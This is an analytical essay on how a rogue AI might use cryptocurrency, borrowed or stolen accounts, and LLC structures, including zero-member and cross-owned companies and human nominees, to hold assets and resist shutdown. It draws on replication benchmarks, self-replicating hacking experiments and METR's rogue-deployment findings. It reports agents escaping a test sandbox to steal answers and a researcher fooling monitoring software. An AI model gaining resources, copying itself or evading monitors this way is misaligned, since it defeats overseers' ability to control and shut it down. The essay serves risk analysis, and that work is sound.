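# What a legal entity gives a rogue AI beyond cryptocurrency wallets and stolen identities

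## What is a legal entity, and what is a rogue AI?

A legal entity is something other than a human being that the law treats as a person. It can own property, make contracts, and bring or defend lawsuits in its own name. Registered companies are the most common kind, but universities, cities and states are also legal entities. A rogue AI is an AI agent that acts without any person or organisation controlling it. No AI system is a legal entity in the United States today, but one might come to control a company.

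### Persons and things

Lawyers in the Western tradition divide everything into persons, who can hold rights and duties, and things, which persons can own but which can own nothing themselves. Kurki, in *Legal Personhood*, calls this the orthodox view and argues that it oversimplifies the law. For example, American slaves before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet courts could try them for crimes and they could appeal their convictions. But he grants that the idea of a capacity for rights makes sense in private law, where people acquire rights and duties by dealing with one another. Private law covers buying, hiring, borrowing and insuring, so the orthodox view is adequate for most of what follows.

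Here, legal capacity means the power to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The phrase is also used, mainly in disability law, for the power to make decisions about one's own affairs. A newborn baby has only the first power. In many European countries, a baby can own a house outright, while a guardian signs the papers and deals with the tenants. A company can likewise own a house but needs somebody to act for it.

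An AI is not a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary opposing such bans, accepts that AI systems have no independent rights or duties under current US law. The law has not settled whether they are products, services, platforms or something else.

A federal appeals court touched on whether a machine can own property in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register the copyright in a picture with his software as its sole author, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The judges reasoned in part that a copyright belongs to its author from the moment of creation, and that a machine can neither own property nor sign it away. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship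 claim for artwork copyright*. The decision is weak authority for a general rule about AI, because it interprets a single statute and the judges themselves pointed out that married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books while the law barred them from owning the copyrights. The general rule rests on the lack of any American law that gives an AI the capacity to own or transfer property.

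Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for things including AI, land, weather and plants. AI Frontiers expects little immediate effect, because AI had no legal personhood to lose; the laws mainly stop judges from granting it later. They leave open whether software can run a company, which is itself a legal person.

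Two cases look like exceptions. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which Kurki regards as a marketing stunt. Virginia's code gives sidewalk delivery robots the "rights and responsibilities" of a pedestrian, but Kurki suggests asking what happens when a car crushes one. The driver would presumably compensate the robot's owner, not the robot.

### Why a company counts as a person

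Companies became legal entities because it was useful. Roman cities could own property and make contracts. Medieval monks could not own property, so church lawyers found a way for monasteries to own it, and Pope Innocent IV classed such bodies as fictional persons that could hold assets but could not be excommunicated. Seventeenth-century trading companies brought the idea into business. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) identifies the two practical gains as continuity and limited risk. A supplier to a firm with forty owners can sign one contract with the firm, which has its own assets and debts, instead of signing with all forty and starting again whenever one dies. If the firm fails, creditors can ordinarily claim only what it owns, though courts sometimes hold the owners liable when they have used the firm for fraud.

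Theorists disagree about what a company is as a legal person, and the disagreement bears on AI. Some see a company as shorthand for the people who have agreed to act together, so a company with nobody behind it looks like a contradiction. Others hold that the state creates the company, so it needs people only if the statute requires them. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, notes that in practice the state decides whether to recognize a legal person. He still rejects the argument that if companies can be persons then AI systems should be too, because a company's decisions ultimately trace back to people and an AI's may not.

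### The parts of a company

The limited liability company, or LLC, is the legal form that matters most here. Its owners are called members, and it runs by the terms of a private document called its operating agreement. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a manager as a person whom that agreement names or designates as manager. Members and managers must both be persons, and the Act's definition of a person lists human beings, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments, other LLCs and any other individual or entity, but does not mention software.

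Each LLC must also keep a registered agent in the state. The agent is a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company and passes them on, so anyone who wants to sue the company knows where to deliver the claim.

Incorporation here means registering an LLC. To do this, one or more authorised persons sign and file a short certificate. According to the Delaware Code, the certificate must give the company's name and the details of its registered office and agent, while the names of members and managers are optional. Whoever signs it swears under penalty of perjury that it is true. Once the state has the filing, the company exists as a separate legal entity until the certificate is cancelled.

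Suppose Larkspur LLC has a single member, Fenwick LLC, and a Ms Ortiz owns Fenwick. Ortiz is Larkspur's beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. If she pays a Mr Hale to appear as Larkspur's manager while she makes the decisions, Hale is her nominee. Using a nominee can be lawful, but it separates the name on the documents from the person who decides. The identity checks that banks and other firms make on their customers, and on the people behind corporate customers, are meant to reveal who that person is.

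An AI in control of Larkspur would be in roughly the same position as Ortiz. But a beneficial owner is by definition human, so a truthful answer to the bank's question might name nobody.

Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an LLC left with no members could buy a house or file a lawsuit on software's instructions, though Bayern supposes that a hundred lawyers would all deny that software can do either. Delaware is also considering a legal entity called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. The AIC could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits within a supervised trial, according to Stan (2026) in *Delaware AIC*. It was still a proposal in November 2026, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

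### A key, an account and a capacity

It is easy to run together three facts about an AI that pays its own way.

A rogue AI may hold the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. A private key is a secret number, and whoever knows it can sign a message that moves the coins at the matching address. The computers that run the network check the signature but not who made it. Software can sign as well as a person can, because signing involves only information.

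A rogue AI may also use an account in somebody else's name. An account is an ongoing arrangement between a customer and a firm, such as a bank or an email provider. Someone else with the password can operate the account, but the firm's arrangement is still with the customer.

Legal capacity is a status, and no quantity of keys or passwords adds up to it.

Suppose an agent rents a server for $300 a month and pays three months in advance. It might find a host that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't ask for a name. It might use the account of a woman called Dana, who has either lent it or had her password stolen by the agent. Or it might rent through Larkspur LLC. The server works the same way in each case, but the choice affects who has which legal rights and duties if the host later sends an extra bill, breaks its promises, or closes the account while holding the $900.

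| How the agent rents | Who owes the bill | Who can enforce the deal | Who loses if the host closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet key, no name | Nobody whom the host can readily sue | Nobody | The agent loses the server and the money, with no claim to either |
| Dana's stolen account | As a rule not Dana, who agreed to nothing; the host or a card company usually absorbs the cost | Nobody on the agent's side | The agent loses the server; any refund goes to whoever's money paid for it |
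| Dana's borrowed account | Dana | Dana | The agent loses the server; Dana has the claim to a refund |
| Larkspur LLC | Larkspur, out of its own assets | Larkspur, through a lawyer | Larkspur loses the server but keeps its claim to the $900 |

The first row needs a qualification. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model state law in the United States, validates contracts made by software, and American courts attribute them to the software's user or principal. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, whose slip binds the writer. If a rogue AI made the contract, the host might pursue whoever last ran the system, or its developer, and a court might agree to treat that party as the principal. But the usual reasoning is hard to apply when no human directed the purchase.

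The last row applies to both parties. Larkspur can sue the host, and the host can sue Larkspur and, if it wins, collect from whatever Larkspur owns. An agent paying from an anonymous wallet doesn't face that risk. Neither side is likely to go to court over a $300 server, so the company may add almost nothing there. But for a ten-year lease on a warehouse, an unenforceable promise would be close to worthless to both sides.

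### Rogue AI

An AI is rogue if no human controls it, whether or not it is malicious. An agent that carries out a fraudster's instructions is not rogue, because the fraudster controls it and already has legal capacity. An agent that misbehaves on a firm's computers is not rogue either, as long as the staff can still switch it off. Human help does not by itself stop an agent from being rogue. If a rogue agent pays a courier, it remains rogue because the courier does not direct it.

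Nominees blur the line between a rogue AI and one under human control. On paper, Mr Hale can cut off the software, empty Larkspur's bank account and start closing the company. A court would start from his title, but whether the AI is rogue depends on what he would actually do. If he would never use those powers, the AI effectively has a company, but if a frightening call from the police would make him use them, the AI is at least partly under his control.

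The threat is hypothetical, so the question is what a rogue AI could do if one existed, and how much difference a company would make. AI Frontiers lists as a risk of AI legal rights that a powerful system might use ownership, contracts and control of companies to accumulate wealth or political influence. It adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might be able to do this without legal status. If so, incorporation adds much less risk, at least for the strongest systems.

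Testing it takes two cases. In one, the AI is an account-only agent: it has cryptocurrency wallets and borrowed or stolen accounts, and nothing else. In the other, the same agent also controls one validly registered company. Its skill and its starting money have to stay the same, because an agent able to build up a profitable business would probably be better at most other things too, and the company would then get credit for the talent. The comparison covers these abilities:

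- owning property, in the sense that a court would order its return
- making contracts that the other side has to honour
- taking on employees, as opposed to paying strangers for single tasks
- holding a bank account
- borrowing money
- buying insurance that pays out after a loss
- getting licences for work that the state restricts
- carrying on after a takedown, when a platform or an official closes some part of the operation

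## What can an AI do with only cryptocurrency and borrowed accounts?

An AI agent with only cryptocurrency and borrowed accounts can rent servers, pay for access to AI models, buy data and hire people for small jobs. It has more trouble earning enough to cover those costs, keeping large sums safe, and staying hidden once somebody looks for it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, agents managed most of the separate steps, but none supported itself in the real world for weeks without human help.

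### What a wallet can buy

An AI needs computing power before anything else. Its program can run on an ordinary server, but the model that does its thinking needs much more powerful chips. The AI can rent those chips and run a model that anyone may download, or it can pay a company for each use of a model the company hosts. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) lists sellers that accept cryptocurrency for model access and cloud servers. The paper regards a wallet as necessary for any agent that supports itself, because the payment network cannot disable the wallet.

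Even quite simple software can handle the renting. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, wrote a program called EternalSeedBox, which runs on a rented server, shares freely licensed videos and holds a Bitcoin wallet. It contains no AI model. Every twelve hours it applies fixed rules:

- If less than two days of rent remain, it sends its coins to the richest other server in the fleet and lets its own lease run out.
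- If less than 30 days remain, it renews the lease.
- If it would still have about 90 days of rent left after paying for a new server, it rents one, installs a copy of itself there and passes on some of its money.

The researchers ran the program against imitations of the Bitcoin network and of SporeStack, a marketplace that sells servers for Bitcoin, using a real price of €98 a month per server. They gave the first server €10,000. Within 25 simulated days the fleet had grown to 33 servers, and by day 153 every one had expired. At that price, €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of rent in total, enough to run a single server for more than eight years. Copying protects the fleet against losing any one machine, but it brings in no money.

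In a second run, the researchers paid the servers a simulated income, and the fleet kept going for all 510 days of the test. They set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their imitation network lost about half the payments, so the run gives little evidence of whether real customers would pay enough. The fleet also had human help, since a person set up the first server and the researchers could change the program on every server by editing one shared copy of the code. All the servers came from one supplier, so an outage there would have stopped the fleet from renewing or growing.

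A wallet can also pay for online services one request at a time. The most widely used system for this is x402, which works in three steps, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). A program asks a server for something, such as data, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The payment is usually in USDC, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. Cloudflare, Stripe, Amazon and Google have all built x402 into products, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026).

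Most of the payments aren't purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made over 280 days on Base, one of the networks that carry them. They totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About 21% were fictitious, with money returning to the same wallet or moving in a closed loop, and another 64% passed between linked wallets. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, though as much as $20.3 million might have been genuine. They also couldn't tell whether an AI acting alone had made any given payment, because a person's script leaves the same record.

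An agent using x402 would not find much to buy. The 25,163 offers in the main catalogue directed payments to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. The x402 protocol shows that software can pay without a bank, but it is weak evidence that agents already operate this way.

Some registrars sell domain names (website addresses) for cryptocurrency. But a registrar normally asks for the buyer's name and contact details, and it can suspend the domain if they are false, much as an online service can suspend an account.

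An agent can also pay people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire humans for tasks and hold the pay in escrow until the work is done. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 tasks visible there on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. Posters had submitted 99 of the tasks through channels meant for software. The researchers could not rule out that people were using those channels, so nobody knows how many of the 99 an AI posted on its own. Workers could not tell either, because the site's records marked 300 of the 303 tasks as posted by humans.

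Half the tasks drew at least 29 applications, so an agent with money would have had plenty of volunteers. It is less clear whether the work would have got done, because the site listed 37 tasks as completed but showed no worker hired for 35 of them. The sample covers one day on a site that was a few weeks old, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising before others repeat the study on more platforms.

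### What a borrowed account adds

Many sellers don't accept cryptocurrency, and many check their customers' identities. A borrowed account solves both problems because it has a card or bank balance attached and its holder has already passed the identity checks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, singles out identity verification as a particular weakness of the models that researchers had tested for the ability to copy themselves. For an agent that cannot pass the checks, one verified account might be more useful than a large cryptocurrency balance.

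An agent can get access to an account without stealing it. People who run agents at home often give them passwords and card details so that they can do errands, and the agent still has these if its owner dies or loses interest. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* suggests that an agent could also pay a person to open an account or buy hardware for it. Stolen accounts tend to last the shortest time, because the holder or the firm may notice and change the password.

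With a borrowed account, the agent can use the large cloud companies, sell its work on freelance sites and receive ordinary money. It can also reach an audience. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Qu and colleagues give as an early example, ran a social media account as well as a wallet. But the account holder's limits still apply, so an AI using a credit card with a $2,000 limit can't owe more than $2,000 on it.

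### Why it is hard to spend a lot

Cryptocurrency networks can transfer $5 million as easily as $5, so any limit on the size of a purchase comes from the sellers. The purchases described so far cost 32 cents, $25 and €98. An agent can sometimes get around this limit by splitting an order, since a hundred small servers from ten different hosts can do many jobs as well as servers rented under one large contract. It can't split a warehouse or a year's use of thousands of linked chips, and sellers of such things usually want a signed contract with somebody they can identify. Pearson describes wealth outside the legal system as in many ways trapped, because its holder cannot use it to buy property, enforce contracts or safely leave money with an intermediary.

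The agent also has to pay in advance, because a seller who cannot sue the buyer will ask for the money first. An ordinary business can often pay its suppliers after its customers have paid it, but an EternalSeedBox server has to hold weeks or months of rent in reserve, which ties up cash. If its income stops, it goes offline when the prepaid time runs out, even if customers would have come back a week later.

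If a seller takes the money and delivers nothing, the agent can't sue. The payment system won't help either. Ling and colleagues explain that in x402, the firm that passes on a payment never returns it. This matters little for small, repeated purchases, because a host that keeps one month's €98 and delivers nothing loses a customer who might have paid for years. The agent is fairly safe as long as its future business is worth more to the seller than the money at stake, which is not the case for a large one-off purchase.

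Escrow helps with small jobs, but it makes both sides depend on the platform. One of the two researchers who studied RentAHuman did a small task there and submitted proof, but the work was never accepted or paid for. An agent could lose money on such a site just as easily.

The holder of a borrowed account can also take the money in it. Suppose Dana, who lent her account to the agent in the earlier example, gets $50 a week for its use. If the balance is $300, she does better to keep lending the account. If it is $30,000, she can take more than eleven years' worth of fees at once, and the agent cannot sue her. So the agent can safely leave only a modest balance with her unless it pays her a great deal. It can keep the rest in its own wallet, where Dana can't take it, but the issuer of a coin such as USDC can still freeze it.

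### Earning enough to keep going

Qu and colleagues write the condition for an agent to support itself as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is the revenue it can expect on average. The costs, in order, are for running the model, other tools, rented servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

Rough figures from their paper suggest that an agent might come close to covering its own costs. One AI company reports that its model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. A server at EternalSeedBox's price adds about €23. One builder reported that an agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Together, these figures would have the agent roughly break even, before the cost of tools, fees and failures. But the figures come from different systems, and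 the agent had help. A person built it, and a platform paid out the money, which normally requires an account in somebody's name.

Even leading agents, however, had low success rates in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects. One reported rate was 2.5%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a current agent could probably earn more. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs only one narrow line of work that pays. They list projects such as Spore.fun, where agents with wallets reproduce and compete, but say that most depend on a single source of income, typically launching novelty coins. People designed and started all of these projects.

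A rogue AI could also turn to crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise steady revenue may find that illegal work pays better, and criminal groups already rely on cryptocurrency. The break-even calculation for a dishonest agent could therefore be quite different, and nobody has good figures for it.

### Copying itself and staying online

An agent on a single server stops when the host switches that server off, even if it has plenty of cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can last only if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown, where each λ is a rate, such as copies per week). Several groups have tested whether models have the skills to do this.

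The UK government's AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The institute tracked 11 of the tests over time. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at getting money and computing power, where a company might be expected to help, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

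The agents worked alone on each task, but the institute had simplified the tasks and tested them separately. It judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to do everything in sequence without being noticed. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked. But models do sometimes break into computers without permission. Pearson recounts that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and got into another company's servers to steal the answers and improve their score. They did not try to set themselves up elsewhere.

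An agent might also take over computers instead of renting them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a machine and install a working copy of an AI model on it. Excluding refusals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, and Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, in 2 of 36. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs.

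These numbers overstate how close the models are to escaping. The researchers made the machines easy to break into and gave them no defences. Because their makers keep the model files private, the Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves and instead installed a weaker model that anyone can download. A smaller downloadable model did copy itself, and in one run it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. No one intervened after the start, but people had given the order, rented the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target.

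METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust.

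METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents could not have made a large deployment robust enough to stay hidden from an active investigation, or to keep running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were good at long programming jobs whose results were easy to check, and much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one exercise, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI at Anthropic and fooled or disabled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read much of an AI's reasoning.

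METR's conclusion is a judgement based on tests, incidents and company information. It did not observe a rogue deployment, and it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The companies could redact information and could have left the project without anyone being told. METR's findings also concern agents inside a company, which use its computers for free but which the company has strong reason to look for. An agent with only outside accounts has to pay for servers, and its host may have thousands of other customers and little reason to look closely. Weakness at stealth and strategy would hurt an agent in either setting. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings may already be out of date.

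*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, graded the evidence on eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including the ability to copy itself. The evidence for each rated no higher than "weakly plausible", on a scale that runs up to "highly plausible". The reviewers treat weak evidence as a reason to collect more rather than to dismiss a risk. They graded only studies found by August 2025, so they did not consider the break-in experiments or METR's assessment.

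### When only the instructions spread

An agent can also spread without copying its model. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, turns a commercial model into an agent that can use a computer and keep working for long periods. Each OpenClaw agent has its own instructions, personality and memories, stored in a few text files. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, puts the size of these files at about 50 kilobytes. The files for a large model can take up a terabyte, roughly 20 million times as much.

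To make a copy, the agent puts the text files on another server, installs OpenClaw there and starts it. The copy uses the same commercial model, which still runs on the model maker's computers. In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself, and it does so with her cloud account while she sleeps. A rogue agent could do the same with an account that somebody had lent it and forgotten about. Some hosts offer a small server for free, so the first copies might cost very little, though the agent would still have to pay for the model.

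Because it relies on outside companies, such an agent is easier to stop than one that runs its own model. The essay considers four ways:

- The host can switch off the server.
- The company behind the model can refuse its requests.
- Financial firms can cut off its money, which is easier with credit cards than with cryptocurrency.
- Defenders can exploit security flaws in OpenClaw or similar programs.

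The agent could respond to a refusal by switching to another model, including one it can download. This works only if the agent behaves in much the same way on the new model, and *Persona self replication experiment* offers some evidence on whether it would. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to favour a persona that had been popular on Reddit, let the persona choose what a successor should keep, and used its choices to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o. On a scale that compared the persona with six alternatives, the fresh copy's preference for it rose from −1.08 to +1.38. The same training raised the preference of Meta's Llama only from +0.25 to +0.42.

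This persona had a lot of help from the researchers, who built the whole process and used a stronger AI model to run parts of it. They report that pasting a conversation into a different model does not reliably bring back the same character. But an account-only agent may not need to keep its character. It needs its passwords and plans, which text files can hold, and the skill to earn money and avoid attention, which depends mostly on the model. An agent forced onto a weaker model might keep its memories but lose the skills it relied on to keep running.

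### What the baseline covers

An account-only agent can do these things well, at least while it has money:

- rent ordinary servers, pay for access to AI models and buy other online services
- make many small payments without a bank
- find people willing to do small, one-off jobs

It does these things badly, or only with luck or human help:

- earn enough honest money to cover its costs
- make large purchases, or ones that depend on a seller keeping a promise for years
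- keep a large balance in an account that belongs to somebody else
- pass identity checks in its own right
- stay online when a capable opponent is trying to shut it down

It cannot do these things at all:

- own property in the sense that a court would order its return
- hold the other side to a contract in its own name
- have a bank account, insurance policy or licence in its own name

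## Can an AI control a company without a human behind it?

Unlike an AI that has only accounts, a company can own a building or hold a supplier to a contract. To use these powers, an AI would have to decide what the company does, with nobody both able and willing to overrule it. It could probably do this today if a person helped it register the company. It is much less certain that the person could then leave and the company could lawfully continue with no human owner or manager.

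### The zero-member LLC

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that ordinary LLC statutes already allow a company of this kind. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A person, the founder, registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as a piece of software decides.
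3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment that belongs to the software system, along with any intellectual property rights in it.
4. The founder withdraws.

The LLC now has no members. In an ordinary LLC, the members can take a decision back from the software by rewriting the operating agreement, but here nobody is left to do that. The company still has to obey the law, and the state can still regulate it, sue it or try to dissolve it.

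If the software decides to buy a house, the LLC makes the contract and owns the house, because the operating agreement treats the software's decision as the LLC's. The software itself never becomes a legal person. Companies already act through software on a small scale, as Bayern points out, when it accepts an online order or gives an employee a scheduled raise.

The software does not need to be intelligent. Bayern's examples include a simple service that brokers cloud storage for cryptocurrency. But a court has to be able to verify what the software decided, which could be a problem for a rogue AI. If it had copied itself onto thirty servers or switched to a different model, it might give several answers to one question, and the operating agreement would have to specify which one bound the company. The company would also need a lawyer whenever somebody sued it, since a defendant that does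 not respond can lose by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire a lawyer in advance, with authority only to defend the company.

The first step raises no difficulty, because single-member LLCs are now routine, though lawyers once doubted whether a company could have a single owner. On the second step, Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz has objected that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too vague for courts to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary.

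The third step is simple if the founder owns the software. A rogue AI may have no clear owner, or its owner may be a developer that wants to switch it off. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) proposes rules for AI that nobody can trace to an owner. If only one person or firm uses the physical server the software runs on, that party would own it. If it runs on a large cloud company's machines, it would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access and took custody of it, and the government could offer bounties for doing so. Fagan wants to bring ownerless AI back under somebody's control, and a court would defeat that purpose by accepting the AI's own LLC as the first taker. The rules are only a proposal, but they rest on old property doctrines that a court could apply. A rogue AI therefore could not rely on the third step as easily as the willing founder in Bayern's account.

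### Can the last member leave?

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Matt Scherer argued, in blog posts in 2017 and an article in the *Nevada Law Journal* in 2019, that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. Bayern, whose essay is mainly a reply to him, reports several arguments from the wording of the statutes:

- New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so an LLC with nobody in it would no longer be an LLC.
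- The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law behind the statutes of Florida, Washington and Wyoming, expects either members or managers to run the company.
- New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests that the legislature had human beings in mind.

Bayern responds that definitions in general explain words and do not lay down rules. New York's definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and another part of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one category or the other, regardless of who, if anyone, belongs to it. Despite the pronouns, companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

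Bayern also shows that memberless LLCs have precedent. Virginia lets a founder register an LLC with no members and sets no default limit on how long it may stay that way. The uniform act allows the same thing to accommodate "shelf" companies, which their creators register and set aside for later use.

Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, which seems to rule out a company that runs indefinitely without them. Scherer doubts that an operating agreement can change when an LLC must dissolve. Bayern answers that the act lists the dissolution rules an agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. The founder could therefore write a different period into the agreement before leaving.

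A dissolved LLC continues to exist during a winding-up phase that can last for years. In that phase it can still sell property and go to court, and people who are not members can run it. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision to argue that dissolution ends a corporation's existence completely, but New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year. Bayern concludes that an algorithm could control even a dissolved company during winding up.

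Bayern has the stronger argument on the text of the uniform act, but the step from shelf companies to a working business is weaker. A shelf company does nothing until somebody takes it over, and Bayern accepts that it differs from a company that software operates. A court could agree that an LLC may lack members for a while and still hold that the legislature never meant it to do business that way permanently.

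Courts sometimes refuse to read a statute literally when the result would be absurd, and Bayern thinks Scherer's objection is really based on this principle. He replies by considering how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. It is hard to see what claim they could bring, since nobody has cheated them. If the court declares the LLC dissolved, it then has to decide whether the seller gets the house back and keeps the money, or whether the state auctions the house.

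The example favors the robot because nobody is harmed. A case about a rogue AI would more likely be brought by someone with a real complaint, such as an unpaid supplier, a defrauded customer or a state attorney general. Bayern would have the court deal with the abuse and leave the company's status alone, as courts do when people misuse ordinary LLCs. A judge might well do that and never reach the question of membership. But a judge who did reach it would have more reason to side with Scherer than in the example of the house.

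Two practical points support Bayern's argument. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement before challenging it. The technique also needs to succeed in only one state, because courts in other states generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs. But Bayern cites no decision about an LLC run by software alone, so the argument remains a prediction about how a court would rule.

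### Companies that own each other

Bayern describes how a founder can withdraw without leaving a company with no members. The founder creates two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that defers to software, has each admit the other as a member, and then withdraws from both.

In the earlier example, Ms Ortiz owned Fenwick LLC, and Fenwick was the only member of Larkspur LLC. If Fenwick admitted Larkspur as a member and Ortiz then withdrew, each company would own the other. Anyone looking for Larkspur's human owner would find Fenwick, and then Larkspur again.

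This is easier with LLCs than with corporations. Delaware's corporation statute bars a corporation from voting its own shares, including shares held by another corporation it controls, because managers could otherwise use them to keep themselves in power. Typical LLC statutes have no such rule. Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote, since the operating agreements leave every decision to the software.

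LLCs that are each other's members literally satisfy a rule that every LLC must have a member. A court that believed every company needs a human somewhere behind it would consider this arrangement no better than an LLC with no members, but it would have to base that belief on something other than the membership rule.

Another of Bayern's techniques keeps human members but leaves them powerless. An LLC might have 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. If any new business decision needs 990 votes and 20 members have agreed in advance to vote no, no proposal can pass. Four members who supported the project could get much the same result by requiring a unanimous vote to interfere with the software running the company and promising one another not to seek dissolution. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC when a member asks, but they rarely do.

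If a rogue AI involved a thousand strangers, any of them might talk to a journalist or the police. The smaller version needs only a few people, but they have to keep wanting an AI to run a company.

### The easier route: a person who stays

All of these techniques begin with a human founder. In summer 2025, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission she thought AI agents could raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. She made the remark in passing, and the article does not list the touches. They presumably include the signature under penalty of perjury and the requirement that members and managers be persons.

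An AI that controlled one company might not need a new founder for each additional one. Delaware law treats an LLC as a person and lets it be a member of another LLC, so the first company could own the others. Someone with authority would still have to sign each certificate of formation.

Once an AI has found a willing person, the simplest arrangement is for that person to stay involved. Mr Hale, the nominee in the earlier example, could register Larkspur himself, remain its only member and manager, and do whatever the AI asked. This arrangement wouldn't require a court to accept a new legal theory. On paper, Larkspur would look like any other small company in a state that, according to Quinn, has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses.

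Bayern considers this arrangement fragile because it lasts only as long as the person cooperates. A sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take what the company has earned. An agent that has only a borrowed account faces the same risk from Dana, who lent it hers. Dana, though, would be taking money the agent had put in her account, whereas Hale would be using the ordinary powers of an owner.

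The operating agreement can limit those powers. Under the uniform act, even a single-member company's agreement can require an outsider's approval, or some other condition, before anyone amends it. But such a clause helps only if somebody enforces it, and a rogue AI that sued Hale would have to identify the plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyer.

The AI has to choose which risk to run. A company with a human nominee is on sound legal footing, but that one person can ruin it, while a zero-member LLC has nobody inside who can take the money, but its existence depends on an untested reading of the law. A small operation would probably do better with a nominee. The zero-member LLC becomes more attractive as the company gets richer, but others then have more reason to challenge it in court.

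An AI can also do much of a manager's work in a business that people set up and could presumably close. Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI could handle. According to Quinn, its AI agent, Luna, decides on stock and prices and hires employees. Luna is not rogue, but the shop opened without any special legal form for AI-run companies, so a rogue AI would not need one for this kind of work either.

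### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would let approved applicants test AI agents as company managers. The trial would last 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test.

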